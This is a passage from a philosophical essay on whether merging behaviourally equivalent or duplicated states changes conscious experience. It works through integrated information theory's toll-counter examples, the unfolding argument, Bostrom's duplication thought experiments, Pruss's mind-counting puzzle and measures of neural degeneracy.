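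These studies are therefore strong evidence against treating movement as the only output that matters to experience. They don't show that two states can differ in experience if every possible input would lead to the same brain signals from both. No experiment could detect such a difference from those signals, because any signal that revealed it would distinguish the two states. In the toy model, the scanner that shows only imagery gives the same readings for the calm patient and the frightened one. To find out that she is afraid, a researcher would have to measure something else or ask her, and once the model includes that measurement or question, the two states are no longer equivalent.

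## Three counters with the same state diagram and different parts

Even if we had settled on an interface and the system had no redundant states left to merge, its experience might still depend on what condition each of its parts is in when it is in a given state, which minimization ignores. Integrated information theory (IIT), associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies this. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with three circuits that count coins at a toll gate.

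### A toll gate that counts to eight

Each circuit has three units that can be on or off, which gives eight states, numbered 0 to 7. A coin moves the circuit to the next state, or from 7 back to 0. If no coin arrives, the state stays the same. The gate opens on every eighth coin, when the circuit returns to 0.

The eight-state machine is already minimal. Every state is reachable, and each is a different number of coins away from the next opening, so for any two states, some number of coins opens the gate from one and not from the other. For example, the gate opens after three more coins from state 5 and after six from state 2. All three circuits implement this machine, so if experience depended only on the minimal machine, they would either all have the same experience or all have none.

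We can see how such circuits might differ by designing two of our own. In the table, the three digits give the states of units A, B and C, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

| State | Binary counter | Gray-code counter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 110 |
| 3 | 110 | 010 |
| 4 | 001 | 011 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 |
| 6 | 011 | 101 |
| 7 | 111 | 001 |

In the binary counter, each coin flips A. It also flips B if A was on, and C if A and B were both on. In the Gray-code counter, which changes only one unit with each coin, a coin turns A on if B and C match and off if they don't. If A was on, B takes the opposite of C's value and C stays the same. If A was off, B stays the same and C takes B's value.

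Nobody watching the gate could tell these counters apart, but their units interact differently. In the binary counter, A affects B and C, and neither affects A. In the Gray-code counter, every unit affects the other two.

### What integrated information measures

Supporters of IIT start from features they think every experience has, such as being specific and unified. They then require the physical basis of an experience to have corresponding causal features. On their view, a conscious system must affect itself as a whole, and not just through parts that would work equally well separately.

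The theory measures this with system integrated information, written φs. We take the system's present state and work out how probable it makes the next state. Then we cut some of the connections between units by replacing the signals they carry with random ones, and work out the probability of the same next state again. The loss on the effect side is

φ = *p* log₂(*p* / *p*cut),

where *p* is the probability with the connections intact and *p*cut is the probability after the cut. A similar calculation covers the state's possible causes, and the theory uses the smaller of the two results. It evaluates φs at the system's weakest point, the cut that does the least damage relative to the number of connections it could affect.

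When the binary counter is in state 1 and a coin arrives, the next state is certain. B and C have no connections to A, so a cut from B and C to A changes nothing. The probability stays at 1, the logarithm is 0, and so φs is 0. In the Gray-code counter, the same cut makes A equally likely to be on or off. The probability of the correct next state falls to one half, a loss of 1 ibit, the theory's unit for information weighted by probability. Every other cut in that state also causes a loss.

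A set of units forms a complex if its φs is higher than that of any set that overlaps it. According to IIT, only complexes have experiences. A distinction is a group of units in the complex that has its own irreducible cause and effect within the complex. Relations are the overlaps between the causes and effects of distinctions. Φ is the sum of the φ values of all the distinctions and relations. Supporters of IIT identify the character of an experience with the whole structure of distinctions and relations, and its amount with Φ.

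Albantakis and colleagues calculated these values for their three counters in state 1, with unit A on and the others off. The names in the table are for convenience.

| Counter | φs of the three units | Φ | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 2 ibits | 21.01 ibits | One complex with six distinctions and many relations |
| Sparse | 2 ibits | 3.64 ibits | One complex with fewer distinctions and relations |
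| Split | 0 | No single value | Several small complexes, each with low Φ |

Like our binary counter, the split counter is not integrated as a whole, because A sends signals to the other units and receives none. The rich and sparse counters are equally hard to divide, but the rich one has almost six times as much Φ. According to IIT, the rich and sparse counters would differ in the character and amount of experience, and the split counter would contain separate, minimal experiences instead of one.

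These numbers are calculated from a formula and don't measure anything a counter feels. The calculated Φ of the same circuit has also changed between versions of a paper. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis and colleagues analyse a network of five units in which one, E, is on. In the 2022 version, Φ was 10.79 ibits, and switching E off raised it. In the 2023 journal version, Φ is 22.26 ibits, and switching E off lowers it. The values for the rich and sparse counters are the same in both versions, but the split counter breaks into two complexes in the 2022 version and three in the 2023 version. The claim that wiring affects Φ is much more secure than any particular value.

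### Eight states and 40,320 ways to build them

To build the eight-state machine from three binary units, an engineer must assign each state its own combination of on and off. There are eight combinations available for state 0, seven for state 1, and so on, which gives 8! = 40,320 possible assignments.

Many of these assignments differ trivially. The engineer could swap the roles of the three units in 3! = 6 ways, and exchange on and off within any of them in 2³ = 8 ways, without changing how the parts interact. The assignments therefore fall into 40,320 / 48 = 840 families of 48. Instead of three binary units, the engineer could also use a single eight-position dial, or a two-position switch and a four-position dial.

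Under IIT, then, "the experience of the minimal machine" has no definite meaning for an abstract machine until someone specifies its parts. A physical device already has parts, and under the theory the relevant level (molecules, neurons or groups of neurons, for example) is the one at which the system's φs is highest.

Albantakis and Tononi (2019), in *Causal Composition*, examined how much the choice of parts can matter. They considered every rule for three binary units under which each of the eight states has exactly one predecessor. Each rule is a reordering of the eight states, so there are also 8! = 40,320 of them. Under 5,040 of these rules, the units pass through all eight states in a single loop, as the counters do while coins keep arriving. Any of the eight states can be the one that opens the gate, which again gives 8 × 5,040 = 40,320 assignments.

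All 5,040 looping systems have 3 bits of effective information, the measure that would have preserved the parity machine's switch for 0s, but they differ in integration. Albantakis and Tononi used a simplified version of Φ, which was zero for some of the systems and well above zero for others. They also compared each of the 40,320 rules with the rule that runs the same sequence backwards. In more than half of the pairs, the two systems differed in simplified Φ, the total information their subsets specified about one another, or both.

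### Whether merging states raises or lowers Φ

These comparisons hold the number of states constant, so they don't show what happens to Φ when we merge redundant ones. I know of no IIT analysis that compares a redundant system with its minimized version. The nearest comparisons are between a small integrated system and a larger one with the same function. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes an example by Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, in which the smaller system has non-zero Φ and the larger one, which has no feedback, has zero. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) reports that Findlay and colleagues modelled a standard computer simulating a simple integrated system, and found that the computer's causal structure differed fundamentally from the simulated system's. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues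 that a computer would probably break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran.

In Tononi and Koch's example, the smaller system has higher Φ. But the two systems differ in both wiring and size, so we can't attribute the difference in Φ to the removal of redundancy. We can get a better idea of what removing redundancy does by modifying the toll counters, although the cases that follow are not from the IIT literature.

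Suppose we add a fourth unit, D, to the rich counter. D flips each time the gate opens and affects nothing else, so it can't be part of the other units' complex, and the rich counter still has a Φ of 21.01 ibits. The machine now has sixteen states, and minimization merges every two that differ only in D, which leaves the original eight. Unplugging D would minimize the machine without affecting the complex. But minimization determines only which states to keep, and an engineer could instead build the eight-state machine as the split counter, which would destroy the complex. If the engineer started with the split counter plus D and then built the rich counter, Φ would rise.

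Minimization can also reduce Φ to zero. Suppose we disconnect the rich counter from the gate, so that it keeps counting but never opens the gate. Its units still interact as before, and IIT assigns it the same Φ. But all eight states now produce the same output forever, so minimization merges them into one. A device with only one possible state can't make a difference to itself, so its Φ is zero. This resembles the prime tester that always outputs zero, except that here IIT specifies what the merger destroys.

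The theory even implies that states a system never enters can affect its experience. In the journal version's analysis of the five-unit network, Φ is a little below 22.26 ibits when E is off but could come on. If E is stuck off, Φ falls to 3.35 ibits, although every unit is in the same state as before. Suppose that E could come on but no input the network receives ever activates it. Minimization would remove the states in which E is on, since they are unreachable, leaving E as a unit that can only be off. The network would behave the same, but according to IIT its experience would shrink.

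Albantakis and colleagues conclude that "degeneracy" keeps complexes small, but this doesn't show that IIT favours removing redundancy. They use the word for several states leading to the same next state, not for different parts that can do the same job. *System Integrated Information* also finds that degeneracy in this sense affects how much information a system can integrate. Behaviourally equivalent states need not be degenerate. For example, states a and b of the parity machine are equivalent, but on input 0 each leads to the other, and on input 1 they lead to different states.

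When equivalent states do converge, merging them can raise IIT's measure of how specifically a state picks out its cause. The measure is the probability of the selected cause times the information the state gives about it. Suppose a lamp on a toll counter shows whether A was on one step earlier, and nothing responds to the lamp. Each state that the four units can reach then has two possible predecessors, which differ only in the lamp. The measure is ½ × log₂ 8 = 1.5 ibits with the lamp and 1 × log₂ 8 = 3 ibits without it. But the lamp doesn't lower the Φ of an integrated counter, because IIT leaves the lamp out of the complex.

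### Two circuits with the same diagram

*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) argues that this sensitivity to parts is a reason to reject Φ as a measure of consciousness. A philosophical zombie behaves exactly like a conscious being but has no experience. Hanson and Walker construct pairs of circuits with the same number of units and the same state diagram. One circuit in each pair has feedback and a positive Φ. In the other, signals between units travel in only one direction, and Φ is zero.

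Each circuit in their smallest pair has two units. In the circuit with feedback, one unit turns on if both units were on (AND), and the other turns on if at least one was (OR). In the circuit without feedback, one unit copies its own previous state (COPY), and the other is an OR unit.

| Abstract state | What it does | AND/OR circuit | COPY/OR circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | stays in P | 00 | 00 |
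| Q | stays in Q | 11 | 01 |
| R | stays in R | 01 | 11 |
| S | goes to R | 10 | 10 |

To find a circuit without feedback, Hanson and Walker look for a way to split the states into two equal halves so that states in the same half always move to the same half. They then split each half in the same way until every state is on its own. Each round of splitting defines one unit, which depends only on itself and the units from earlier rounds. For the toll counter, the first round separates even states from odd ones, the second separates states by their remainder after division by 4, and the result is the binary counter.

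They also do this for a circuit of three gates with feedback. In its counterpart, one unit flips at every step, another never changes, and the third copies the second. They say the members of each pair differ only by a permutation of their state labels, and ask what the circuit with positive Φ experiences that the other doesn't. They conclude that any measure of consciousness should give the same result for all systems with the same state diagram. They add that evolution couldn't favour Φ for its own sake, since an organism could perform the same computation without it.

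This requirement is weaker than canonical functionalism because it covers only systems whose states match one to one. It therefore allows the four-state and two-state parity machines to differ in experience, which canonical functionalism does not.

Hanson and Walker calculated Φ with an earlier version of IIT. Their smallest example fails in the 2022 version, where φs is zero for the AND/OR circuit too. If the AND unit is off, it stays off whatever the OR unit does, so cutting the connection between them changes nothing. Similar reasoning applies when both units are on, and no state leads to the one remaining combination, 10. But the objection doesn't depend on this pair, because the three toll counters also have the same state diagram and differ in Φ.

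A more serious limitation is that some machines have no feedback-free version made of binary units. Suppose a gate opens on every seventh coin. In a chain of binary units that each depend only on themselves and earlier units, the first unit repeats its behaviour every one or two coins, and each later unit can at most double the length of the cycle. The chain's cycle length is therefore always a power of two, so it cannot be seven. Hanson and Walker appeal to the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which guarantees that every automaton breaks down into a one-way chain of simpler automata. But for this gate, the chain may include a component with seven states, and building that component from binary units would reintroduce feedback.

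Supporters of IIT can reply that the matched circuits differ in more than their labels. Suppose that both units are off and we turn the first one on. In the AND/OR circuit, that unit turns off again at the next step and the OR unit comes on. In the COPY/OR circuit, the first unit stays on forever. Albantakis and colleagues say that anyone could discover such differences in their counters by manipulating the units and observing the results.

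Albantakis and Tononi give a further reason that concerns systems connected to an environment. They take three units that interact with a fourth, which stands for the environment, and replace the three with others that have the same state diagram. The whole system then behaves differently unless they also change the environment's rule, because the environment responds to particular units rather than to abstract states. Similarly, a gate wired to open when all three units are off will open at the wrong time if we install a counter that uses 101 for state 0.

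This shows that the difference between the circuits is real, but not that it affects experience. One can always rewire the gate, and then no driver would notice the new counter. Hanson and Walker recognize that someone could define a system's behaviour by its components. They object that nothing could test whether the components affect experience, so we would have to assume that they do. Chalmers faces the same objection, because his combinatorial-state automata would also distinguish the matched circuits.

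### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues had already raised a related problem in *The unfolding argument* (2019), which doesn't require the two systems to have the same number of states. A recurrent network is one with feedback loops. To unfold it, we build a fresh copy of its units for every time step and connect each copy only to the next one. A toll counter unfolded over a hundred steps would have 300 units, and the signal for each coin would go to the copy for that moment. For those hundred steps, it would open the gate exactly when the original did, although its signals would only travel forward. After that it would run out, as Aunt Bertha's table eventually does.

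Doerig and colleagues argue that scientists test theories of consciousness against what people say and do, and that a recurrent network and its unfolded version behave identically. Brain measurements can't settle the matter independently, because the theories differ on which measurements indicate consciousness. If the unfolded network is conscious, IIT is false, since the network has no feedback and its φs is therefore zero. If supporters of IIT insist that it isn't conscious, no experiment could show that they are right. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT, and any other theory that ties consciousness to causal structure, is either false or outside science.

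Albantakis and colleagues, who support IIT, accept that a system without feedback could do anything a conscious system does and have no experience. They consider this a consequence of the theory, not a refutation of it. They propose to test the theory on humans, who we know have experiences, and then extrapolate. They predict, for example, that Φ will be high during wakefulness and dreaming and low during dreamless sleep and anaesthesia, and they report that complexity measures inspired by IIT have distinguished conscious from unconscious people. The philosopher Niccolò Negro discusses the disagreement in a 2020 paper whose title contrasts "phenomenology-first" with "third-person" approaches to consciousness.

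I think this reply answers the charge that IIT is unscientific, but not the worry about evidence. Evidence from ordinary brains can support a theory even if nobody can directly check some of its consequences. But the results on sleep and anaesthesia don't favour IIT over a functionalist theory that makes the same predictions about brains and also attributes experience to the unfolded network. Losing integration also disrupts what a brain does, so both theories can explain why people in dreamless sleep have no experience.

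IIT does make predictions that would distinguish it from such a rival. For instance, Albantakis and colleagues expect experience to change when the strength of connections between neurons changes, even if the neurons' activity stays the same. But a person can report a change in experience only if the change affects the activity that produces speech. If activity stayed the same everywhere, the report would too, and the same difficulty would arise within a single human brain.

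The exchange has continued without settling this point. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* repeats that the debate will depend on how well each theory explains human consciousness, not on how sophisticated artificial systems become. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the possibility of conscious AI, agrees with IIT's supporters that the theory implies an unconscious system could perform any behaviour of a recurrent one. The functionalists Kanai and Ma have moved away from judging consciousness by behaviour alone. Their revised functionalism, in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, allows a recurrent network and its unfolded version to differ in consciousness.

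## A computer in which every part is doubled

Minimization might change the character of an experience, its amount, or both. Duplicates make it easier to study the amount separately. Two conscious computers running the same program in lockstep have the same minimal machine as one of them alone. If we switch one off, the other still goes through exactly the same states, so there is little reason to think its experience would feel different, but there might be half as much experience in total. Deleting the record kept by the parity machine's switch for 0s might instead change what the experience is like, though nobody would call that switch a second mind.

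"Amount" here means how many experiences of a given kind there are, whereas Φ is meant to measure how much experience a single system has. In IIT, two unconnected copies of a conscious circuit are two complexes, because cutting between them changes nothing. Kanai and Ma's original proposal is less clear. If we treat the pair as one system, how much experience it has depends only on its minimal machine, so it has no more than a single computer. If we treat the computers as two systems, the proposal implies only that they feel the same.

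### Two brains in the same state

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines two brains that are identical down to their atoms and in the same conscious state. He uses "Duplication" for the view that there are two experiences, and "Unification" for the view that there is one, with both brains as its basis. He defends Duplication and sets aside whether there would be one person or two.

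One of Bostrom's arguments is ethical. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world, so the pain gives us no reason not to copy it. Bostrom finds this implausible. But a judgement about what matters doesn't determine how many experiences there are. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2017) considers running a computer emulation of the same good life many times. He points out that someone could believe each run is a distinct life with its own experiences and still think the repeats add nothing of value.

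Bostrom also argues that the universe is probably infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. If Unification were true, we could never cause a pain, because every possible pain would already exist. Under Duplication we can cause a new one, but infinitely many would already exist, so the total wouldn't rise. Duplication therefore helps only if we care about the particular experiences we cause as well as the total.

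Another argument against Unification is that it would make observations poor evidence. Suppose the cosmic background radiation is at 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, a small fraction of observers will get a reading of 3.1. Our reading of 2.7 is good evidence because correct readings are far more common. Under Unification, each possible experience occurs only once, however many brains have it, so incorrect readings would be as common as correct ones. A supporter of Unification could reply that an experience carries more weight when more brains support it, but that comes close to admitting that duplicates add to the amount of experience.

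Bostrom says that under Unification your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 pm, when it enters a state no other brain has been in, and stop at 10:34. This seems unfair to Unification as he defines it, since a brain that shares an experience with another still supports that experience. But Unification does imply that whether a pinprick adds a pain to the world depends on what is happening in distant galaxies.

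Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains on an operating table. Surgeons swap them piece by piece until each has taken the other's place. The subject never seems to cross the table, so Zuboff concludes that it was on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two experiences at every moment, whichever brain we say has moved.

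### Splitting the wires

If duplicating a brain creates a second experience, the second experience must begin at some point in the process. To find that point, Bostrom assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. He imagines one made of copper wire that simulates both a mind and its world, so that any copy with the same starting state would stay in step with it.

We imagine a plane running lengthwise through each wire, insert a sheet of insulation along it, and then pull the two halves apart. Doing the same to the memory cells and gates gives two complete computers. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and separating halves that are already insulated doesn't affect how either works, so Bostrom concludes that one experience becomes two when the insulation goes in.

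The insulation changes what would happen if something went wrong. Before it was added, current would have flowed around a blockage in the upper half of a wire through the lower half. Now each half would respond separately to whatever happened to it. But nothing does go wrong, and both halves carry the same signals as before.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022), in *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, describe a water-powered computer that is easier to divide. A stream stands for 1 and no stream for 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and fall into a cup above the output pipe, while a single stream shoots past it. Pushing a thin sheet through the middle of every pipe and gate gives two computers, and pulling it out gives one again, with no change in the amount of water. If each running computer has its own experience, we could multiply conscious beings by inserting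 the sheet. They call this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit" and think that theorists who want to avoid it will have to accept ambiguous boundaries between conscious beings. Computationalists might find the exploit less troubling because they already deny that experience depends on the quantity of material.

Bostrom also considers dividing the computer gradually. Suppose we double every gate but join the outputs of each pair before they reach the next pair. He thinks there is still only one experience, because a single gate does too little to support an experience. We can then let the doubled stretches run longer before they rejoin. Once a stretch is large enough to support some experience on its own, that part of the experience exists twice. When the stretches cover the whole computer, the whole experience exists twice.

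All these versions go through the same matched states as long as nothing fails, so minimization reduces them to the same machine. If Bostrom is right, reducing two separate computers to one halves the amount of experience, but reducing paired gates to single gates doesn't change it.

### Fractions of an experience

We could also put very thin insulation everywhere at once and thicken it gradually. Bostrom models thin insulation as devices that let signals cross between the halves at random. In a very lucky run, the devices might block every signal, so the halves would run separately. He suggests that a system doesn't implement a computation if it mimics the computation only by luck. Since the devices can be more or less reliable, the doubling would also come in degrees.

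The same problem arises with a single computer, so rejecting Duplication doesn't avoid it. If each gate gives the right output with probability 0.99, a run of 1,000 gate operations will go exactly right about once in 23,000 attempts. If each gate's probability were almost 1, a successful run would clearly count as running the program, since real computers aren't perfect. If it were 0.5, the outputs would be random, and the program would not have run even if they all happened to be right.

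Bostrom thinks it implausible that the experience would appear suddenly at some exact probability in between. It also cannot appear piece by piece, because every gate is equally unreliable. He concludes that the quantity of an experience can vary while its character stays the same, so that a system might have 0.85 of an experience. A pain that fell from 1 unit to 0.3 would feel the same, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

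The argument assumes that a gate with probability 0.99 is an imperfect ordinary gate, but we could instead call it a perfect implementation of a probabilistic gate. The computer would then fully implement a probabilistic automaton, and changing the probabilities might change the character of the experience as well as its amount. Even if only the amount varies, the argument doesn't give a scale. Gates halfway between chance and certainty might produce half an experience, a tenth of one, or almost a whole one.

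Bostrom considers the alternative that it is sometimes indeterminate whether a program has run, but he thinks fractions could make our concept of a mind more precise in such cases. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, also argue that the number of subjects need not be a determinate whole number. One objection is that nobody can imagine being such a subject. They reply that the demand to imagine this may be contradictory, since it asks us to imagine one determinate experience where there isn't one. Alternatively, they suggest, imaginability may be the wrong test, because humans can't imagine a bat's echolocation either.

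Chalmers argues that experience survives the replacement of neurons with chips because the subject could never notice a change. Bostrom replies that if the amount of experience can vary while its quality stays the same, it could diminish without the subject having anything to notice. He adds that this undermines only one argument for Chalmers's principle and doesn't show that the principle is false. Merging redundant states could reduce experience in the same undetectable way.

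### Three cells and a vote

If two copies of a component disagree, there is a fault, but the disagreement doesn't show which copy is wrong. A third copy makes it possible to settle the matter by majority vote. Suppose a memory device stores one bit in three cells and displays the value that at least two of them hold. At each step it resets all three cells to that value, unless an input sets a new value.

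| Cells | Display | When the state arises |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | Normal operation |
| 001, 010, 100 | 0 | One cell fails while the bit is 0 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 1 | One cell fails while the bit is 1 |
| 111 | 1 | Normal operation |

The possible inputs are "store 0", "store 1", "wait", and a fault that flips one cell just after the reset. The four states with a majority of 0s display 0, and they respond identically to every input because the reset first corrects any cell that disagrees with the other two. The four states with a majority of 1s display 1 and also respond identically to every input, so the eight states merge into two. If we don't count faults as inputs, six of the eight states are unreachable, and minimization removes them, leaving the same two.

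If we counted faults and there were no reset, all eight states would be distinct. For example, flipping the first cell of 000 gives 100, which displays 0, but flipping the first cell of 001 gives 101, which displays 1.

In the two-state machine that includes faults as inputs, a fault leaves the stored bit unchanged. But if an engineer built that machine with a single ordinary cell, a fault would flip the bit. She would need spare cells, or a cell that never failed, to get the behaviour the diagram describes. If she used three cells and each failed independently 1% of the time, two or more would fail together only about 0.03% of the time.

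A functionalist could say that losing this reserve in the merger makes no difference to experience. On this view, what the device would have done if told to store 1 is part of what makes it a memory, but its response to a failed cell only shows how well it was built.

This is plausible for the character of experience, but less so for the amount if we count experiences as Bostrom does. He counts two insulated computers as two because they would diverge if something disturbed one of them. That is a fact about states in which the copies disagree, as they do in the six fault states. Someone who dismisses such states as engineering can't use them to explain why there are two experiences. By Bostrom's criterion, three whole computers that vote only on their final output would have three experiences, while a computer that votes after every gate would have one.

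On Bostrom's view of unreliable gates, the reserve can also affect the amount of experience. If every gate is right with probability 0.99, replacing each with three such gates and a perfect majority vote raises the probability to about 0.9997. Removing the spare gates would then reduce the amount of experience even during a run in which no gate failed. If the gates were perfect, removing the spares would make no difference.

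### Two minds or three?

In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* (2004), Alexander Pruss argues that functionalists can't correctly count two copies of a mind. He describes a mind as a network of boxes with inputs, outputs and internal states. Each box has a "broken" state, and a system with a broken box is dead. According to functionalism, any system with the same organization as a mind is a mind, and if it goes through the same history as a conscious mind, it is conscious too.

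Let A be a deterministic mind of this kind, and A\* a duplicate far away. Pruss defines a third system, A\*\*, by pairing each box in A with its twin in A\*. A pair is in a given state when both twins are in that state, and it is broken if they differ. The twins never differ, so A\*\* has the same history as A, and functionalism implies that it is a conscious mind. Duplicating one mind therefore gives three minds instead of two. If we say that a mind can't be part of another mind, then A and A\* are not minds, and only A\*\* is left.

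Pruss considers the reply that A\*\* is not a genuine system because it contains everything twice. But A\*\* has no spare capacity, because damage to either twin puts the two out of step and stops it working. The voting memory, by contrast, keeps working when its copies disagree. Another reply is that the halves of A\*\* are unconnected, but we could connect their inputs and outputs. Pruss thinks this wouldn't create a third mind any more than linking two people's eyes and muscles would.

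If the broken state seems artificial, we can station a watcher at each pair of boxes to blow up both copies if they ever differ. They never do, so no watcher acts, but the combined system now clearly has a way to break. Pruss finds it absurd that watchers who do nothing could create an extra mind, or that this mind might vanish if one of them fell asleep.

Someone might instead accept that there is only one mind, because the two copies have exactly the same thoughts. Pruss objects that the copies could diverge tomorrow. If they share one mind today, and each keeps its mind over time, they would still share one mind tomorrow, even though they would be thinking different things.

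He also gives a gradual version, in which we double each chip in an electronic mind, then each wire, and finally cut through the solder joints until one set of chips and wires is separate from the other. He asks how many joints we must cut before there are two minds, and thinks any answer would be arbitrary. On Bostrom's account, the answer is vague but not arbitrary, because a part of the experience exists twice once the separated stretch of circuitry could have supported it alone.

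A\*\* is still a possible third mind, and Chalmers's conditions for implementation don't seem to exclude it. We can put any of its boxes into any state by setting both twins, and the other boxes will then respond as the rules require. This case differs from that of a device that implements two different automata, because A, A\* and A\*\* all implement the same one.

Functionalists need a rule for counting minds as well as a rule for implementation. They could refuse to count a whole as an extra mind when it has its organization only because separate parts of it already have the same organization. Two clocks that agree form a larger object that shows the right time, but nobody would say there are three clocks. IIT has a stricter rule, which prevents complexes from overlapping. Pruss objects to the idea that one mind can't contain another by imagining that a tiny conscious person takes over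 the job of one small part of his brain. Pruss would still have a mind, and so would the tiny person. The functionalist rule allows this, because the tiny person's organization differs from that of the whole brain. But functionalists would have to add the rule to their theory, since it doesn't follow from the claim that the right organization is enough for a mind.

Pruss admits that his argument doesn't work if some of the boxes behave randomly, because A\*\* would then have different probabilities from A. A functionalist could avoid the argument by claiming that every conscious material system must be indeterministic, but Pruss sees little reason to believe that.

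### Brains that divide like paper

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's April 2008 story *Where Physics Meets Experience*, beings called Ebborians have brains like thick sheets of paper, which split down their thickness when the Ebborians reproduce. An Ebborian stays conscious throughout the split. For some picoseconds, the charges in each half still tug on those in the other, and the characters argue about exactly when one mind becomes two.

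One of them thinks the question is meaningless because no experiment or experience could answer it. Another suggests that the answer might affect what an Ebborian should expect. Suppose we anaesthetize her, toss a coin, and split her only if it lands heads. If we count the beings who might wake up, there are two after heads and one after tails, so perhaps she should expect heads with probability 2/3. If we split her into 512 instead, the same reasoning gives 512/513.

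The character then imagines rejoining the copies. If 500,000 copies wake up in green rooms and 3 thicker ones in red rooms, counting copies makes green almost certain. But we could then fuse the green copies into one being and the red copies into another. An Ebborian could apparently make herself almost certain to win a lottery by arranging to split into many copies if she won and rejoin them afterward. The character doesn't know what has gone wrong, but he thinks the puzzle would arise even in a world with very simple, fully known physics, so it must come from our poor understanding of consciousness.

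Duplication alone doesn't lead to the lottery trick, because it implies only that there is more green-room experience until the copies fuse. The trick also assumes that the number of copies determines how likely you are to find yourself in a green room. Rejecting that assumption would make it harder to accept Bostrom's argument about the background radiation, which relies on a similar link between how common an experience is and what we should expect.

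In a discussion of Yudkowsky's follow-up, *The Conscious Sorites Paradox*, a reader suggests that a half-split Ebborian might be 1.5 people. This resembles Bostrom's view, but he would distinguish a being with half of her experience duplicated from one whose whole experience exists to degree 1.5.

### Does removing a duplicate remove experience?

Functionalism provides the best reason to think that duplicates never count. Kent notes that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, it shouldn't matter how many times the processing happens. He also doubts that one instance differs sharply from several, since we can regard a computer as several computers in parallel by mentally subdividing its wires. Bostrom could answer that the imaginary halves of an uncut wire can't act independently, so they don't make separate computers.

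Kent's discussion of imperfect copies raises a more serious problem for Unification. Suppose that two emulations of a person differ only in that one pixel is briefly a slightly different shade in one of them. Kent argues that such a small change can't much affect the value of the second life. But if only identical experiences count as one, the change would create a whole additional experience for as long as it lasted. Supporters of Unification could instead count similar experiences as one, but then a chain of small differences could make two experiences that are nothing alike count as one.

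Arguably, removing a duplicate removes experience, because starting an identical computer elsewhere changes nothing inside the first. If the first computer would be conscious on its own, it is hard to see why it should lose its separate experience because of the second. Switching off the first would then end an experience, even though the second kept running and no information was lost.

A supporter of Unification will say that both computers support the same experience, so switching off one doesn't end it. But suppose a thousand identical computers each run a mind in severe pain. On this view, switching off 999 of them would relieve none of the pain, which would end only when the last was switched off.

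## Brains that keep working after losing tissue

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one of the two cerebral hemispheres, the halves of the upper brain, to stop severe epileptic seizures. Some of these patients later finish college and hold regular jobs. A brain that still works with so much tissue gone must have had spare capacity, even though its hemispheres, unlike the halves of Bostrom's sliced computer, are not exact copies of each other. We could treat the operation as a real case of minimization and ask the patient afterwards whether anything feels different. Whether that is a fair test depends on how the spare parts of a brain compare with the equivalent states that minimization merges.

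### Spares that match and spares that differ

In *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) call a system redundant when identical elements perform the same function, and degenerate when structurally different elements do. Two identical torches are redundant, whereas a torch and a candle are degenerate. Both can light a room, but they fail under different conditions, such as a flat battery for the torch or a draught for the candle. The paper distinguishes the two terms because degenerate elements can give different outputs in different contexts.

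Edelman and Gally (2001) argue in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations. In the genetic code, for example, different three-letter DNA sequences can specify the same amino acid.

Nerve circuits can be degenerate too. *Brain’s Best Kept Secret* describes two computer models of the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. The models have completely different synapses and ion channels (pores that let charged particles in and out of a neuron) but fire in the same pattern. Recordings from real animals also show the same rhythm in circuits that differ in structure.

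The two circuits might be behaviourally equivalent if the only inputs are the ordinary ones and the only output is the firing pattern. But if we add a drug that blocks one type of ion channel, the circuit that relies on that channel will slow down or stop, while the other may carry on. One such input is enough to make the circuits inequivalent. Fever, fatigue and alcohol are also inputs to a brain, so two structurally different circuits will rarely be equivalent.

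Injury is another such input. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) uses degeneracy to explain why damaging two brain areas can cause a greater loss than the sum of damaging each alone. If either area can do a job, losing one may have no visible effect until the other is damaged too.

### What the measures count

Tononi and colleagues' measures use mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. For a system with *n* parts, *I*ₖ is the average information that a group of *k* parts gives about the system's output, so *I*₁ is the average for a single part and *I*ₙ is the information from the whole system.

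Redundancy is the information from each part, added up, minus the information from the whole:

*R* = *nI*₁ − *I*ₙ.

Suppose two channels always carry the same bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the output displays it. Each channel gives 1 bit of information about the output, and both together give only 1 bit, so the redundancy is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

Degeneracy compares groups of every size with the share of the information we would expect if it grew in proportion to the number of parts:

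*D* = Σₖ [*I*ₖ − (*k*/*n*)*I*ₙ],

where the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *n*. It is high when small groups tell us more than their share. Tononi and colleagues obtain the information by injecting random activity into the parts and seeing how the output responds, but simple examples with ordinary probabilities are enough to show how the formulas work. With only two parts, *D* is always half of *R*, so the table uses three. In each system, the output displays everything that the parts carry.

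| System | *I*₁ | *I*₂ | *I*₃ | *R* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two independent bits, and a third that shows whether they match | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three independent bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

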